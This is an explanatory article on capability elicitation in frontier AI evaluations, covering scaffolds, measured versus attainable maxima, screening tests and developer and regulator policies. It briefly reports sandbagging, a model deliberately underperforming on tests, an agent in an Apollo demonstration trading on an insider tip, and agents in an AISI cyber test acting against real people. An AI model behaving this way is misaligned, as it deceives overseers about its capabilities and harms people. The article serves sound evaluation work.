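# Capability elicitation in frontier AI evaluations: estimating the best performance a model can reach with the best available tools

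## What is capability elicitation, and in what sense does it give an upper bound?

Capability elicitation means trying to get the best performance that an already trained AI model can reach on a task. Evaluators do this with frontier models, the most capable models of their time, to judge what a model could help someone do, such as break into a computer network or make a biological weapon. They try different prompts, tools, surrounding software and amounts of computation, and sometimes train the model further. The same model can fail a task under one setup and complete it under another.

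The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests new models on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that takes a human expert about 20 hours. No model can finish it in a plain chat window, however much it knows about hacking, because nothing runs the commands it writes and the next step depends on what the network sends back. So evaluators give the model a command line and software that returns each output to it and lets it try again after an error. Even then, a run can stop too early. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports that no tested model solved the task with fewer than 30 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026), by May 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos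 Preview had finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

### The model and what surrounds it

In the narrow sense, a model, such as GPT-5.5, is only the trained network, a large set of numbers called weights that are used to turn input text into output text. People use a system, such as ChatGPT, which combines the model with standing instructions, safety filters, tools and an interface.

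A tool is any program that the model can call, such as a web search, a Python interpreter or a command line. A scaffold, which many engineers call a harness, is the software around the model that lets it act in steps, call tools, keep notes and retry. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes a scaffold as a set of tools, a prompting procedure and some error handling. Inference compute is the computation used while the model works on a task, as opposed to during training. Evaluators usually measure it in tokens, and a token budget limits the total text the model may read and write in one attempt.

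Unlike all of these, fine-tuning changes the model's weights, by training it further on a smaller set of examples, such as questions and answers from the field being tested. Open Philanthropy, a funder that invited proposals for better evaluations in 2025, groups fine-tuning, scaffolds, tools and prompts as "post-training enhancements", and elicitation draws on all of them. A set-up is one complete combination of prompt, tools, scaffold, budget and any further training.

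AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* adds two techniques: having the model write several answers and keeping the best, and running several copies of the model that criticise one another's work. AISI cites research in which elicitation techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

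A model's capability is what it can do, while its propensity is what it tends to do when not forced. AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) describes a demonstration of each. In the capability demonstration, which AISI prepared with the evaluation group METR, an AI agent was told to steal a student's login details. It researched the student and drafted a convincing email, but it could not complete all the steps of opening an email account and building a fake university website. For the propensity demonstration, Apollo Research put a model in charge of a fictional company's share portfolio, made it aware that insider trading is illegal, and then had a "colleague" give it an insider tip. The agent traded on the tip 70% of the time. Since it was clearly able to place the trade, the 70% measures its propensity to do so.

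Refusal and inability are easy to confuse in a table of scores, because both appear as a failed task. In its first published technical results, AISI (2024) therefore recorded separately whether the model complied with a harmful request, whether its answer was correct, and whether it completed the task. METR treats ethical refusals as "spurious" failures because a small amount of fine-tuning would probably remove them. Many evaluators avoid the problem by testing a helpful-only model, a version trained to follow instructions without refusing.

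Sandbagging, a model's deliberate underperformance on a test, is harder to deal with because the model's propensity to underperform hides its capability. METR suggests that evaluators check their whole procedure on a model trained to act less capable than it is unless it sees a password. If the procedure works, the model's final score should be the same as it would have been without this training. METR did not make this check a firm requirement.

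### One number, two bounds

Here, *s(M, e, T)* is the score of model *M* on a set of tasks *T* under set-up *e*, such as the share of tasks completed, averaged over repeated attempts. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, uses similar notation for the least scaffold that would still reach a given success rate when the model and tasks are fixed. It presents this idea as a hypothesis.

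A score can change greatly with *e* even when *M* and *T* stay the same. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (3 September 2026) reported that the model scored 62.7% on a set of interactive puzzles with ARC Prize's standard harness. The same model scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing context, as Constantin reported in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (2026). *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, concludes more generally that a capability claim with no account of the elicitation behind it is only a claim about a testing configuration.

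An evaluator's purpose determines which of the two figures they want. Someone ranking models needs rules that are fair to all of them. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, made this point when OpenAI reported 38.3% for its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol against an official 7.8%. He said that general settings open to every customer are acceptable but harnesses custom-made for the benchmark are not (The Decoder, *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*). Someone estimating what a determined attacker could do doesn't need that rule and looks for the largest *s* available, because an attacker may well build a custom harness.

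Let *E* be the set-ups that the evaluators tested, and let *A* be the set-ups open to some particular actor, whether or not anyone has tested them. Then:

measured maximum: *m* = the largest *s(M, e, T)* over all *e* in *E*

attainable maximum: *a* = the largest *s(M, e, T)* over all *e* in *A*

The measured maximum is a lower bound on what the model can do. The model reached *m* under some set-up, so its best score over all possible set-ups is at least *m*. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) likewise describes demonstrated capabilities as a lower bound. This inference requires only that the score be valid. To keep it valid, evaluators improve the set-up on one group of tasks, the development set, and take the final score from a separate test set.

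For a given actor, *m* is also an upper bound only if no set-up available to that actor does better than the best one tested, that is, if *a* ≤ *m*. Evaluators can't test every set-up, if only because the number of possible prompts has no limit, so they have to argue that the untried ones are no better than the best of those they tried. Unlike the lower bound, which rests on observed results, the upper bound therefore rests on a judgment about untested set-ups. The difference *a* − *m* is the elicitation gap. When it is large and positive, the evaluators have under-elicited the model.

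Much apparent disagreement in the field comes from leaving *A* unstated. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, says that its tests should approximate the full capability that the adversary in its threat model could extract, using the best scaffolds then available. The same section calls any one-time elicitation "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". ailabwatch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objected that the whole point of such evaluations is to bound capabilities from above. The two positions are compatible once a date is attached. New scaffolds and techniques keep appearing, so *A* grows while *m* stays where the evaluators left it, and a figure that bounded an attacker in April may no longer do so in October. (The stronger argument, that evaluations can never set upper bounds, comes later.)

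Other authors state the limits of *A* or *E*. Open Philanthropy asks for "reliable upper bounds" within available budgets, so the claim covers only actors who spend no more than that. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), a paper from AISI, tested one simple scaffold and therefore calls its results a conservative lower bound. METR wants evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. It concedes in a footnote that another team trying 100 strategies might find one within a week, and it holds evaluators responsible only for approaches already known to work. Security measures can also prevent testers from using the tools an actor would have. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that AISI had granted internet access to mirror an attacker's tools, then tightened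 it after agents in one of its cyber tests acted against real people.

"Upper bound" is also used to describe single runs. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store, which it did with one avoidable human intervention. They call this upper-bound elicitation because it shows what an agent can accomplish when people remove incidental obstacles. One success proves that the task is feasible but doesn't establish how often a typical attempt would succeed, so they recommend reporting success rates where affordable.

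Even with ten attempts, six of them successful, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 31% to 83%. The number of tries an attacker gets also matters. If the true rate were 60% and the attempts were independent, an attacker with three tries would succeed at least once about 94% of the time.

### A worked example

Suppose evaluators test a model on 100 tasks. It completes 20% of them in plain chat, 35% when it can search the web, and 60% with a scaffold and a full set of tools. The measured maximum is 60%. The table compares this maximum with invented values for what each of five actors could attain.

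| Actor | Best set-up open to the actor | Attainable maximum | Does 60% bound this actor from above? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual user | Plain chat, with better prompts than the evaluators wrote | 25% | Yes, with 35 points to spare |
| Student | Chat and web search | 35% | Yes, with 25 points to spare |
| Small firm | The evaluators' own scaffold, tools and budget | 60% | Yes, exactly |
| Criminal group with good programmers | A scaffold written for these tasks | 70% | No, the gap is 10 points |
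| State agency that has stolen the weights | The same scaffold plus fine-tuning | 80% | No, the gap is 20 points |

The 60% upper bound holds for a casual user, such as a student, even though the test didn't include their prompts, because nothing they can type into a chat window brings the model near that score. One wide test therefore covers several kinds of user, which is a large part of the case for eliciting once instead of imitating each of them. For the student, the bound is true but loose, and 60% would be far too high as a forecast of what they will achieve.

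The bound applies to the small firm only while it keeps to the evaluators' budget. If the firm lets the model run for ten times as many tokens, it is using a set-up that nobody tested, and the score may rise. The same is true if it employs a specialist to watch the run and correct the model's mistakes, since the evaluators measured a model working alone. The 60% score also doesn't apply to other tasks, and it doesn't measure uplift, which is how much better people do a task with the model than with their other resources. A firm whose staff could already complete 58% of the tasks without the model might gain very little.

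### How the practice took shape

Developers were writing risk policies before elicitation had a settled method. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) dates from that December. AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, first described its evaluations in February 2024. It listed automated question sets, expert red-teaming (specialists probing a model for dangerous behaviour), studies of human uplift and tests of AI agents, and it named elicitation only as a research area. METR's guidelines followed in March 2024 with a step-by-step procedure, though METR had not yet used it for a full evaluation and called its recommendations informed guesses. When AISI published results that May, "scaffold" still meant little more than external tools such as a Python interpreter, which the models received for some tasks. By October AISI was listing prompt engineering, fine-tuning and scaffolding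 among its methods, and it admitted that it was far from the ceiling a well-motivated actor could reach. A month later *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), a model argument for showing that an AI system is too weak to do serious cyber harm, cited METR's guidelines as an outside standard for adequate elicitation. OpenAI wrote the best available scaffolds into its own policy in April 2025. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed a model at the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity for the first time, and judged it by what it can do "with the right tools and access". OpenAI was already rewriting the framework behind that judgment by August 2026, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

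## Why elicit once with the widest set of tools instead of testing each user scenario?

In the worked example, a single score of 60% was an upper bound on what a casual user, a student and a small firm could each achieve. The evaluators could have learned more about what each is likely to achieve by imitating them separately, with a beginner's prompts for the casual user and only web search for the student. Many evaluators still begin with one elicitation in each subject area using the widest set of tools, partly because they have little time and partly because one low score can rule out many scenarios, including some that nobody thought of.

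### The list of scenarios has no end

A scenario is one kind of user working with one set of tools in one field. Evaluators can't list every scenario before a model's release because some don't exist yet. AISI notes that users can change a model's capabilities in unforeseeable ways through prompts, fine-tuning or software tools. After the tests, the developer may add web search or a longer context window (the amount of text a model can process at once), and outsiders may release a new agent framework that improves the model's performance without changing its weights.

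Attackers can also combine models. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an industry body's report on how its members test their models, describes pairing a model that is good at ideas with another that is good at carrying them out. Tests of either model alone would miss what the pair can do. A wide elicitation would miss it too, unless the evaluators included the pair as one of their set-ups.

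AISI separates malicious users by their skill at elicitation, their knowledge of the subject, and the computation available to them. Users need subject knowledge to write good prompts and judge the answers. Even if each of these three factors is only low or high, there are eight kinds of user.

Suppose the evaluators settle on 5 types of actor, 4 sets of tools (plain chat, chat with web search, a command line, and a full scaffold) and 3 domains (biology, chemistry and hacking). Testing every combination takes 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 campaigns, where a campaign is one full round of preparing set-ups and running the tasks. A wide elicitation takes 3, one for each domain, because the evaluators search across all the tool sets together and do the work of the strongest actor themselves. Adding a sixth type of actor means 12 more campaigns when testing every combination, but no more for wide elicitation.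 Adding a fourth domain means 20 more when testing every combination and 1 more for wide elicitation.

This comparison somewhat overstates the wide method's advantage. A wide campaign costs more than a narrow one, and it saves money only if it costs less than 20 narrow campaigns. The narrow campaigns would also share tasks and grading software, which makes each of them cheaper. Three domains may also be too few. AISI found that a model's performance can vary greatly between areas of cybersecurity, so a low score in one area doesn't rule out a high score in another. If the evaluators split hacking into four areas, they would need 6 wide campaigns or, by the same count, 120 narrow ones.

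### Days or weeks before release

Evaluators usually get a new model shortly before the public does. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers can run automated comparisons with older models within days. A closer assessment of a model near a threshold of concern takes from a few days to a couple of weeks, and longer if something worrying turns up. Running 60 one-week campaigns in sequence would take more than a year, and ten teams working in parallel would still need six weeks. Three teams could run three wide campaigns at the same time and finish in two weeks.

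AISI designs its tests and drafts the form of its report before a model arrives, so that it can start at once. It leaves the final prompts, tool arrangements and settings open because testers can only find the best ones by working with the model itself. AISI has also considered doing most of the testing on a "proxy", an earlier version similar to the one the developer will release, but it has no settled way to decide how similar the proxy must be.

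A tester who covers many scenarios also learns less about each. In AISI's expert red-teaming, specialists usually test a given scenario only once. If a team can make 600 attempts and divides them among 60 campaigns, each campaign gets 10, which can leave a range for the success rate as wide as the earlier 31% to 83%. With only 3 campaigns, each gets 200. Even if half of those go into finding a good set-up, 60 successes in the remaining 100 put the true rate between about 50% and 70%.

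### How one low score can clear many users

To justify testing only the strongest set-up, evaluators must be able to use its result to draw conclusions about all the weaker ones. Saving time is not enough by itself, because a quick test of the wrong thing is useless.

Let *d* be the danger threshold, the score at which the evaluators would say that a model gives serious help with some harmful activity, and let *m* be the measured maximum, as before. If no actor has a better set-up than the best one tested, no actor's attainable maximum is above *m*. If *m* is also below *d*, every actor's maximum is below *d*. The evaluators can draw this conclusion without knowing who the actors are, so it also covers any user they forgot to list whose set-up is no better than theirs. Sixty separate campaigns would not support this conclusion, because a low score for one imitated user is no evidence about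 a stronger one.

The inference works only when every actor faces the same tasks and the same threshold. In practice, thresholds are often defined for a particular actor. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI defines its "High" level as meaningful help to a novice with basic technical training in making a known threat. Its "Critical" level includes enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. A low score on the novice's tasks doesn't rule out dangerous help to the expert, who is attempting a different task. Evaluators therefore need a separate comparison for each threshold. If two actors attempt the same tasks but one would become dangerous with less help, evaluators should compare *m* with the lower threshold.

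### When more tools give a lower score

So far the argument has assumed that a wider set of tools never lowers the score. This is true by definition when the score is the maximum over set-ups, because adding new set-ups without dropping any can't lower the maximum.

A model given every tool at once can perform worse than it would with fewer tools. Tool descriptions take up part of the context window, the model may choose a bad tool instead of a good one, and every fruitless search uses up tokens from the same budget. Suppose a model completes 55 of 100 tasks with a command line alone, 60 with a command line and web search, and 48 with twenty tools switched on together. Evaluators who ran only the last set-up would report 48% as the ceiling, and anyone with just a command line would beat it by 7 points. Evaluators therefore need to search over a wide range of set-ups, including simple ones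 as well as the one with every tool switched on.

The two better set-ups may succeed on different tasks and together solve 72 of the 100. The measured maximum is still 60%, because it is the best score from using a single set-up on every task. But a hacker can usually see whether an attack has worked, so they can try one set-up, switch to the other if it fails, and reach 72% within the combined budget of both. To estimate the most that hacker could achieve, evaluators have to treat trying one and then the other as a separate set-up with its own larger budget. Switching is much less useful to someone who can't tell a right answer from a wrong one, as is often the case for a novice in a laboratory.

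### A high score calls for a closer look

A test built this way is a screening test, like a cheap blood test that a hospital offers to everyone. It is meant to miss very few dangerous cases, so it raises some false alarms.

In the worked example, the five actors' attainable maxima were 25%, 35%, 60%, 70% and 80%, and the measured maximum was 60%. If the danger threshold is 50%, the model fails the screen. This correctly warns about the small firm, the criminal group and the state agency, but the casual user and the student fall well short of the threshold. Evaluators can't tell from the score alone which users could reach it.

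If the threshold is 75%, the measured score of 60% is below it. Evaluators who stop there are right about four of the actors but wrong about the state agency, which can reach 80% by fine-tuning stolen weights. If they add a 20-point margin for methods they haven't tried, the total of 80% exceeds the threshold, and they investigate further. The Frontier Model Forum recommends leaving such a buffer for better techniques, or treating a result as valid only for a limited time.

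OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets Californian and EU rules, describes the same asymmetry. It says that a weak result on certain tests can be evidence that a model is still below a threshold, while a strong result on the same tests doesn't prove that the model has crossed it. Open Philanthropy considers this a shortcoming of current tests. It wants evaluations that can also "rule in" a risk, so that a strong result is compelling evidence of a capability to cause serious harm. It expects this to require harder and more relevant tasks, adversarial testing, further tests after release, and close work with experts in the field.

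OpenAI went through both stages, first an alarm and then a finding, with Astra, the model it later released as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August 2026 that, after recent evaluations and expert assessments, the company could not rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI then gathered more evidence, ran additional evaluations, and concluded on 1 September that Astra met the threshold. The second stage confirmed the alarm and took 25 days, longer than many pre-release testing periods.

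### What a false alarm costs

Wide elicitation will flag some models that are not dangerous. Suppose 5 models in 100 are above a danger threshold, and wide elicitation flags all 5 along with 19 of the other 95 (a fifth). Only 5 of the 24 flagged models, or about 21%, are dangerous. The 76 unflagged models need no further study, and in this example none of them is dangerous.

If an alarm leads to a follow-up study, the study is worth doing when the chance of danger, multiplied by the harm of missing it, exceeds the burden of the study. If missing a danger would be 100 times as bad as doing the study, it is worth doing whenever the chance is above 1%, and 21% is far above that. The Frontier Model Forum makes the same argument without numbers, saying that developers may prefer to send too many models for further assessment because a missed capability does more damage than an unnecessary test.

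An alarm can lead to much more than a study, though. OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt further development of a model at the Critical level until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. If a halt does a quarter as much harm as a missed danger, it is justified only when the chance of danger is above 25%, and in the example an alarm isn't enough to justify it. On these assumptions, evaluators should investigate on weak evidence but require stronger evidence before they stop a project. OpenAI is more cautious. It says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even with no direct evidence that they had. This policy makes sense if the company believes that a miss would be vastly worse than any delay, but its false alarms do real harm to customers and researchers.

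### Three tiers at the UK institute

In October 2024, AISI described an arrangement of this kind, with three tiers of testing. It called the tiers a work in progress and an ideal end state.

| Tier | What AISI does | When AISI uses it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, light | Automated tests across many areas | To find possible concerns quickly | A few days for the tests, 1–2 weeks with quality checks and reporting |
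| 2, standard | Elicitation tailored by hand to the model, new attack strategies, some expert red-teaming | When Tier 1 suggests a relevant gain over the best earlier models | 1–2 weeks |
| 3, elevated | Full expert red-teaming and sometimes studies of human uplift | After a large jump in capability or worrying results in Tier 2 | Several weeks |

This order saves effort, but it fits poorly with the argument for a single elicitation with the widest set of tools. That argument depends on a strong search at the start, because evaluators can't otherwise rule out concern about any user. Tier 1 is the weakest of the three searches. AISI says it gives low confidence that the tested capabilities are the most advanced possible, and tailored elicitation begins only in Tier 2, after Tier 1 has raised a concern. A model whose abilities appear only with a good scaffold could therefore pass Tier 1 and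 never receive the tailored elicitation that could have revealed them. AISI lists such false negatives among its open scientific questions.

Evaluators can reduce the problem by setting the first alarm low. If tailored elicitation has usually added 15 points in past tests, they should set the alarm for a light test at least 15 points below the danger threshold. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that such estimates may work for a model that improves only slightly on its predecessor. It advises more experiments for a larger jump, because past gains are then a poor guide.

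OpenAI also has two stages. Every covered model goes through automated "Scalable Evaluations", each with a preset score indicating that the model may have reached a capability threshold. The company's Safety Advisory Group, a panel of its own leaders, reviews the results. The group may recommend no further action if the model reached none of the preset scores, or it can order a "Deep Dive" if it wants more evidence. A Deep Dive may include expert red-teaming, laboratory studies or outside evaluators. Unlike AISI, OpenAI asks for strong elicitation in its evaluations generally, including the automated ones. As written, this policy is closer to what the screening argument needs. A developer is also better placed to elicit a model's full capabilities because it has had the model for longer and employs the people who trained it.

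### The case for imitating the user

In the October 2024 document where it proposed wide elicitation, AISI also said that evaluations should realistically simulate the relevant actors. If the worry is an inexperienced person, AISI wants prompts that reflect that inexperience, and it suggests taking them directly from recorded conversations between such users and AI systems.

There is a good reason for this. An expert's prompt already contains some of the expertise. A virologist whose experiment has failed knows which details matter and puts them in the question, while a beginner may write only that it didn't work. The virologist will also notice a wrong answer and ask again. If a model scores 80% with the virologist's prompts, the beginner's figure could be nearly as high, or it could be close to zero. The 80% is still an upper bound for the beginner, and if it had been 10% the matter would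 be closed. At 80% it doesn't answer the question that OpenAI's High threshold poses, which is whether a novice gets meaningful help. (The evidence on how novices actually perform comes later.)

Automated tests also don't include a human user. AISI warns that its own tests don't mirror real use and shouldn't be used in isolation to support strong claims. It uses them to indicate where red-teaming and uplift studies are likely to find something. Uplift studies measure how much a model helps people, which is what the threshold is about, but they take a long time and need very careful design, and AISI considers it impractical to cover every domain with them. The Frontier Model Forum suggests running them periodically to see how the overall risk is changing, instead of tying each one to a particular model release.

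Supporters of the wide test can accept all this and still run it first, since it shows which domains deserve an expensive study. But this advantage shrinks as models improve. One campaign could rule out many scenarios when most models scored below the threshold even with the best set-up, but once almost every new model scores above it, the campaign only confirms what evaluators expected. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models of that family as High in both cybersecurity and biological and chemical risk, from the flagship Sol down to Luna, the fastest and cheapest. A wide test for the High level therefore no longer separates them, though it can still help determine whether a model has reached Critical, the next level up. For the High level, evaluators would now learn more from realistic tests of particular users than from another wide elicitation.

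Some risks don't suit the method. OpenAI thinks many risks of harmful manipulation, such as influence campaigns, are best handled by measures around the model, like monitoring its use, rather than by evaluating it before release.

### What the rules ask for

The main rules refer to realistic actors, though they describe these actors differently. None requires developers to find the best performance that anyone could ever extract.

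The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework aims its tests at "the high end of expected elicitation by threat actors". Testers use the best current scaffolds, the strongest available settings and a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds. The effort depends on how much access outsiders will have. For instance, if OpenAI plans to publish a model's weights, its testers should fine-tune the model, because anyone who downloads it could do the same. In the notation used earlier, the set *A* grows with the access that the developer grants. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI promised a broader version of the framework that would bring safeguards together across training and deployment. It was still using the old levels in November 2026, when it rated a specialised model Critical (CNA, *OpenAI launches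 GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*).

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, sets two minimum standards for elicitation. Signatories must match what the misuse actors in a given risk scenario could realistically achieve, and also the context in which they expect people to use the model, for example with equivalent scaffolds and tools. The second standard matters because ordinary customers sometimes have better tools than criminals. A company that sells its model inside a powerful coding agent can't justify testing it only in plain chat by arguing that attackers lack such tools.

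The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework relies on early-warning evaluations, with alert thresholds meant to be reached before a model gets to a critical level. Testers try to give the model the kind of scaffold that people will probably build around it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 had testers assume that attackers might bypass the model's safety training or steal its weights, and allow for the scaffolds, fine-tuning and expert prompts a realistic attacker could use. Anthropic rewrote that policy in February 2026, so this describes its approach in 2024.

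The Frontier Model Forum's report describes the common practice behind several of these documents, though it isn't a rule. The approach it calls "maximal capability evaluations" seems much less than maximal, because testers simulate threat actors ranging from sophisticated ones with the resources to remove safety restrictions to those who rely on easily available tools and common tricks. How much elicitation is enough depends on what those actors would invest and which techniques they could obtain. The report also recommends that testers separate easily fixed problems, such as a poor prompt, from limits that a particular attacker might occasionally overcome and from real barriers, since otherwise they may overestimate a risk as easily as underestimate it.

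Matching realistic actors usually doesn't mean going back to 60 campaigns. Where several actors could get hold of the model and cause the same harm, a test that matches the strongest actor gives an upper bound for the rest. The EU's wording then leads to much the same work as a single wide elicitation. The two approaches differ when the scenario concerns only novices. A developer who follows the wording on realistic actors could then use weaker methods and report a lower score. That score would be a fair estimate for those novices but not a general limit on the model, so a report needs to state which actor the testers assumed.

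### Why testers remove the safeguards first

Most public models refuse at least some dangerous requests, and many have filters that block others. Evaluators often remove these protections before they measure capability, then assess the protections separately.

Suppose a model can complete 80% of a set of harmful tasks, and its filter blocks 95% of attempts regardless of the task. With the filter on, the model will score 4%. A much weaker model with no filter might also score 4%. If someone finds a trick that gets half of all requests past the filter, the first model's score rises to 40%, while the second model's stays at 4%. Testing the first model only with its filter on would not reveal this difference.

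The Frontier Model Forum says that safety training masks capabilities that even actors with few resources can reach through jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its own rules) or simple fine-tuning. Some developers therefore keep "low-refusal" versions of their models for testing, sometimes with extra training in the dangerous subject. Outside evaluators such as AISI want similar access. AISI asks for a helpful-only version alongside the public version, the ability to switch safeguards on and off, and permission to fine-tune. It needs both versions to assess how much risk the model could pose and whether the existing protections are enough to contain it.

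Testing capability separately from protections also avoids multiplying the scenarios. A developer may offer one model to the public with strict filters and to selected security firms with fewer. GPT-6 Cyber, for example, went at first only to a small group of vetted customers, CNA reported. Evaluators can measure capability once with the protections off and then assess what each set of protections adds, instead of running a new capability evaluation for every set.

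OpenAI divides its reports in the same way, and cites Anthropic's policy as a parallel. A Capabilities Report gives the results of the evaluations. If a model has reached a threshold, a Safeguards Report lists the ways someone could use it to cause severe harm, the protection against each, how well that protection works and how much risk remains. To show protection against malicious users, OpenAI can point to refusals, but it can also argue that it would detect misuse before the harm grew too large, or that the people with access won't misuse the model. Since many safeguards carry over from one release to the next, the company expects most Safeguards Reports to need little new testing. The system card for GPT-5.6 follows the same order, stating the models' capability levels and then describing the safeguards adapted to each model.

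The unprotected score can mislead if read as a forecast. A casual user who meets a refusal will probably give up, and may be able to do almost nothing with the public version. A low-refusal version may also differ from the released model in ways other than its willingness to answer, which is why the Frontier Model Forum wants the tested model to be the same as the released one or very similar to it. The Forum says testing with minimal restrictions makes sense until better security and resistance to jailbreaks make safeguards much harder to get around. Most attackers could then no longer use a capability that only the unprotected model shows, though anyone who had stolen the weights still could.

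## How is a maximal elicitation carried out and reported?

Evaluators who want a model's best performance first choose which version of the model to test, then give it tools and a scaffold. They improve this set-up on the development set, freeze it, run it on the test set, read the transcripts (the full records of what the model wrote and did), and report the result. Much of the work is deciding what to do about failures, since some show a limit of the model and others come from a bug or a poor prompt that a determined user would soon fix.

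Consistent practices for AI evaluations "are only beginning to emerge", according to *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice from the US standards agency NIST seeking comments on draft guidance by March 2026. Evaluators therefore have to combine several guides. METR's guidelines of March 2024 deal mostly with failures, and AISI's 2025 checklist deals mostly with experimental design. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) adds detailed advice on splitting tasks and keeping records. It was written for the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the UK, the US and the EU. It formally excludes tests of AI agents, though the Network thinks its practices apply to many of them.

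### Preparing the model, the tools and the tasks

If the developer has made a helpful-only version, evaluators test that one. If there are several fine-tuned versions or scaffolds, METR wants the best score among them. Evaluators may run them all, or run a few and explain why they expect those to include the best. METR also expects at least basic fine-tuning for following instructions, using tools and pursuing a goal over many steps. A new model that does these noticeably worse than its predecessors probably needs more work before the test begins.

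Evaluators who reach a model through a hosting company should check that it matches the developer's version, because the host may run a compressed copy or allow a shorter context window. The International Network suggests comparing a few early results with the developer's published scores and investigating any large difference.

METR's minimum set-up lets the model reason in steps before it answers, gives it a command line whose output it can see, and includes a way to handle tasks too long for the context window. METR offers basic agents for this but expects developers to have much better ones.

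AISI asks its researchers to start from a baseline, the score of a simple set-up that later changes have to beat. They also decide in advance how they will analyse the results, and they run a pilot study, a small trial that finds faults with little effort. If the command line cuts off every program after ten seconds, researchers can discover this in five pilot runs as well as in 200. The International Network also describes preregistration, in which evaluators write and approve their experiments and a draft report before they start work on the model. This makes it harder for them to pick whichever analysis gives the result they hoped for.

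A team with 200 tasks that follows the Network's rough proportions keeps 4 for exploring by hand, 156 (78%) for the development set and 40 (20%) for the test set. No task appears in two sets, and nobody looks at the test set while improving the set-up. The Network regards tuning and reporting on the same tasks as one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation, because a prompt can end up working only on those tasks. Separate sets don't fully prevent this, because a test task may be a near copy of a development task. The team has then in effect tuned on the test task, which is one form of the data leakage that AISI, in its checklist, tells researchers to avoid. The proportions are only a starting point, and a team with 5,000 tasks could tune on a few hundred and keep the rest for testing.

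The team records every change to the set-up, the reason for it and its effect. Its log might begin like this:

| Change | Reason | Development tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline: short prompt and command line | Starting point | 59 of 156 (38%) |
| Show the model how many tokens remain | It submitted unchecked answers with most of its budget unspent | 72 of 156 (46%) |
| Add web search | It lacked facts about some software | 70 of 156 (45%), discarded |
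| Keep a running file of notes | It lost track of early results on long tasks | 80 of 156 (51%) |

AISI's researchers report negative results, like the one for web search here, so that colleagues don't repeat the work. A difference of two tasks could easily be chance, so the log doesn't show that search hurts performance. But readers who suspect that the final set-up was too weak can see from the log that the team tried search.

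### Which failures the evaluators may repair

METR sorts failures by how easily someone could fix them.

| Type | Example from METR | On the development set | On the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious failure | A bug cuts off the task instructions before the model sees them | Fix every one | Repair it, or count the run as a success |
| Real failure | The model reasons wrongly about a tricky technical concept | Make an honest attempt to remove it by training or a better scaffold | Leave it as a failure |
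| Tradeoff | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Fix the most important ones, or decide to patch them by hand | Leave it as a failure, unless the team had decided to patch it |

A spurious failure has an easy fix that works on almost any set of tasks, while a real failure has no obvious fix. A tradeoff has an easy fix for the task at hand, but that fix may do damage elsewhere. For example, telling the careful model to check less would use fewer tokens on this task but could let errors through on another.

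When a spurious failure occurs in the test, the evaluators can fix the cause and run the task again, patch the problem by hand and let the model continue, or count the run as a success. They can treat a tradeoff the same way if they chose to during development. METR's step-by-step instructions also allow these options for real failures, although its summary of the method rules out correcting them at test time.

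Evaluators need to look at patterns across many runs to classify a failure. If a model always picks plans that are too long for its token budget, the failure is spurious, because one line in the prompt may fix it. If it overestimates what the budget allows on some tasks and underestimates it on others, it is bad at estimating, which is a real failure. Not knowing today's date is a spurious failure, because evaluators can put the date in every prompt, but needing a hint for one particular task is a real one. METR treats a web browser that displays one website incorrectly as a tradeoff rather than a bug, because evaluators who write special code for each troublesome site will end up with a tool that fits only the tasks they have seen. As a rough test, an attentive person with no expertise in the subject should be able to spot and correct a spurious failure.

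METR uses these types to estimate what a moderate amount of further effort would achieve, without making all of that effort. A determined user would fix a bug that cuts off the instructions, so the final score shouldn't depend on it. METR counts a failure as "real" even if a better scaffold would fix it, provided that scaffold would take a lot of work to build. A state agency with a year to work on the model could remove some of these failures, so a low score is much weaker evidence of what the model could do for that agency than of what it could do for someone making a moderate effort.

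### When to stop and freeze the set-up

Development could go on forever, since every improved set-up still fails somewhere. METR lets evaluators stop once they have dealt with all the spurious failures and addressed either every major type of failure or, if new types keep appearing, the five most important causes. An honest attempt to fix a real failure counts as addressing it, even if the attempt didn't work.

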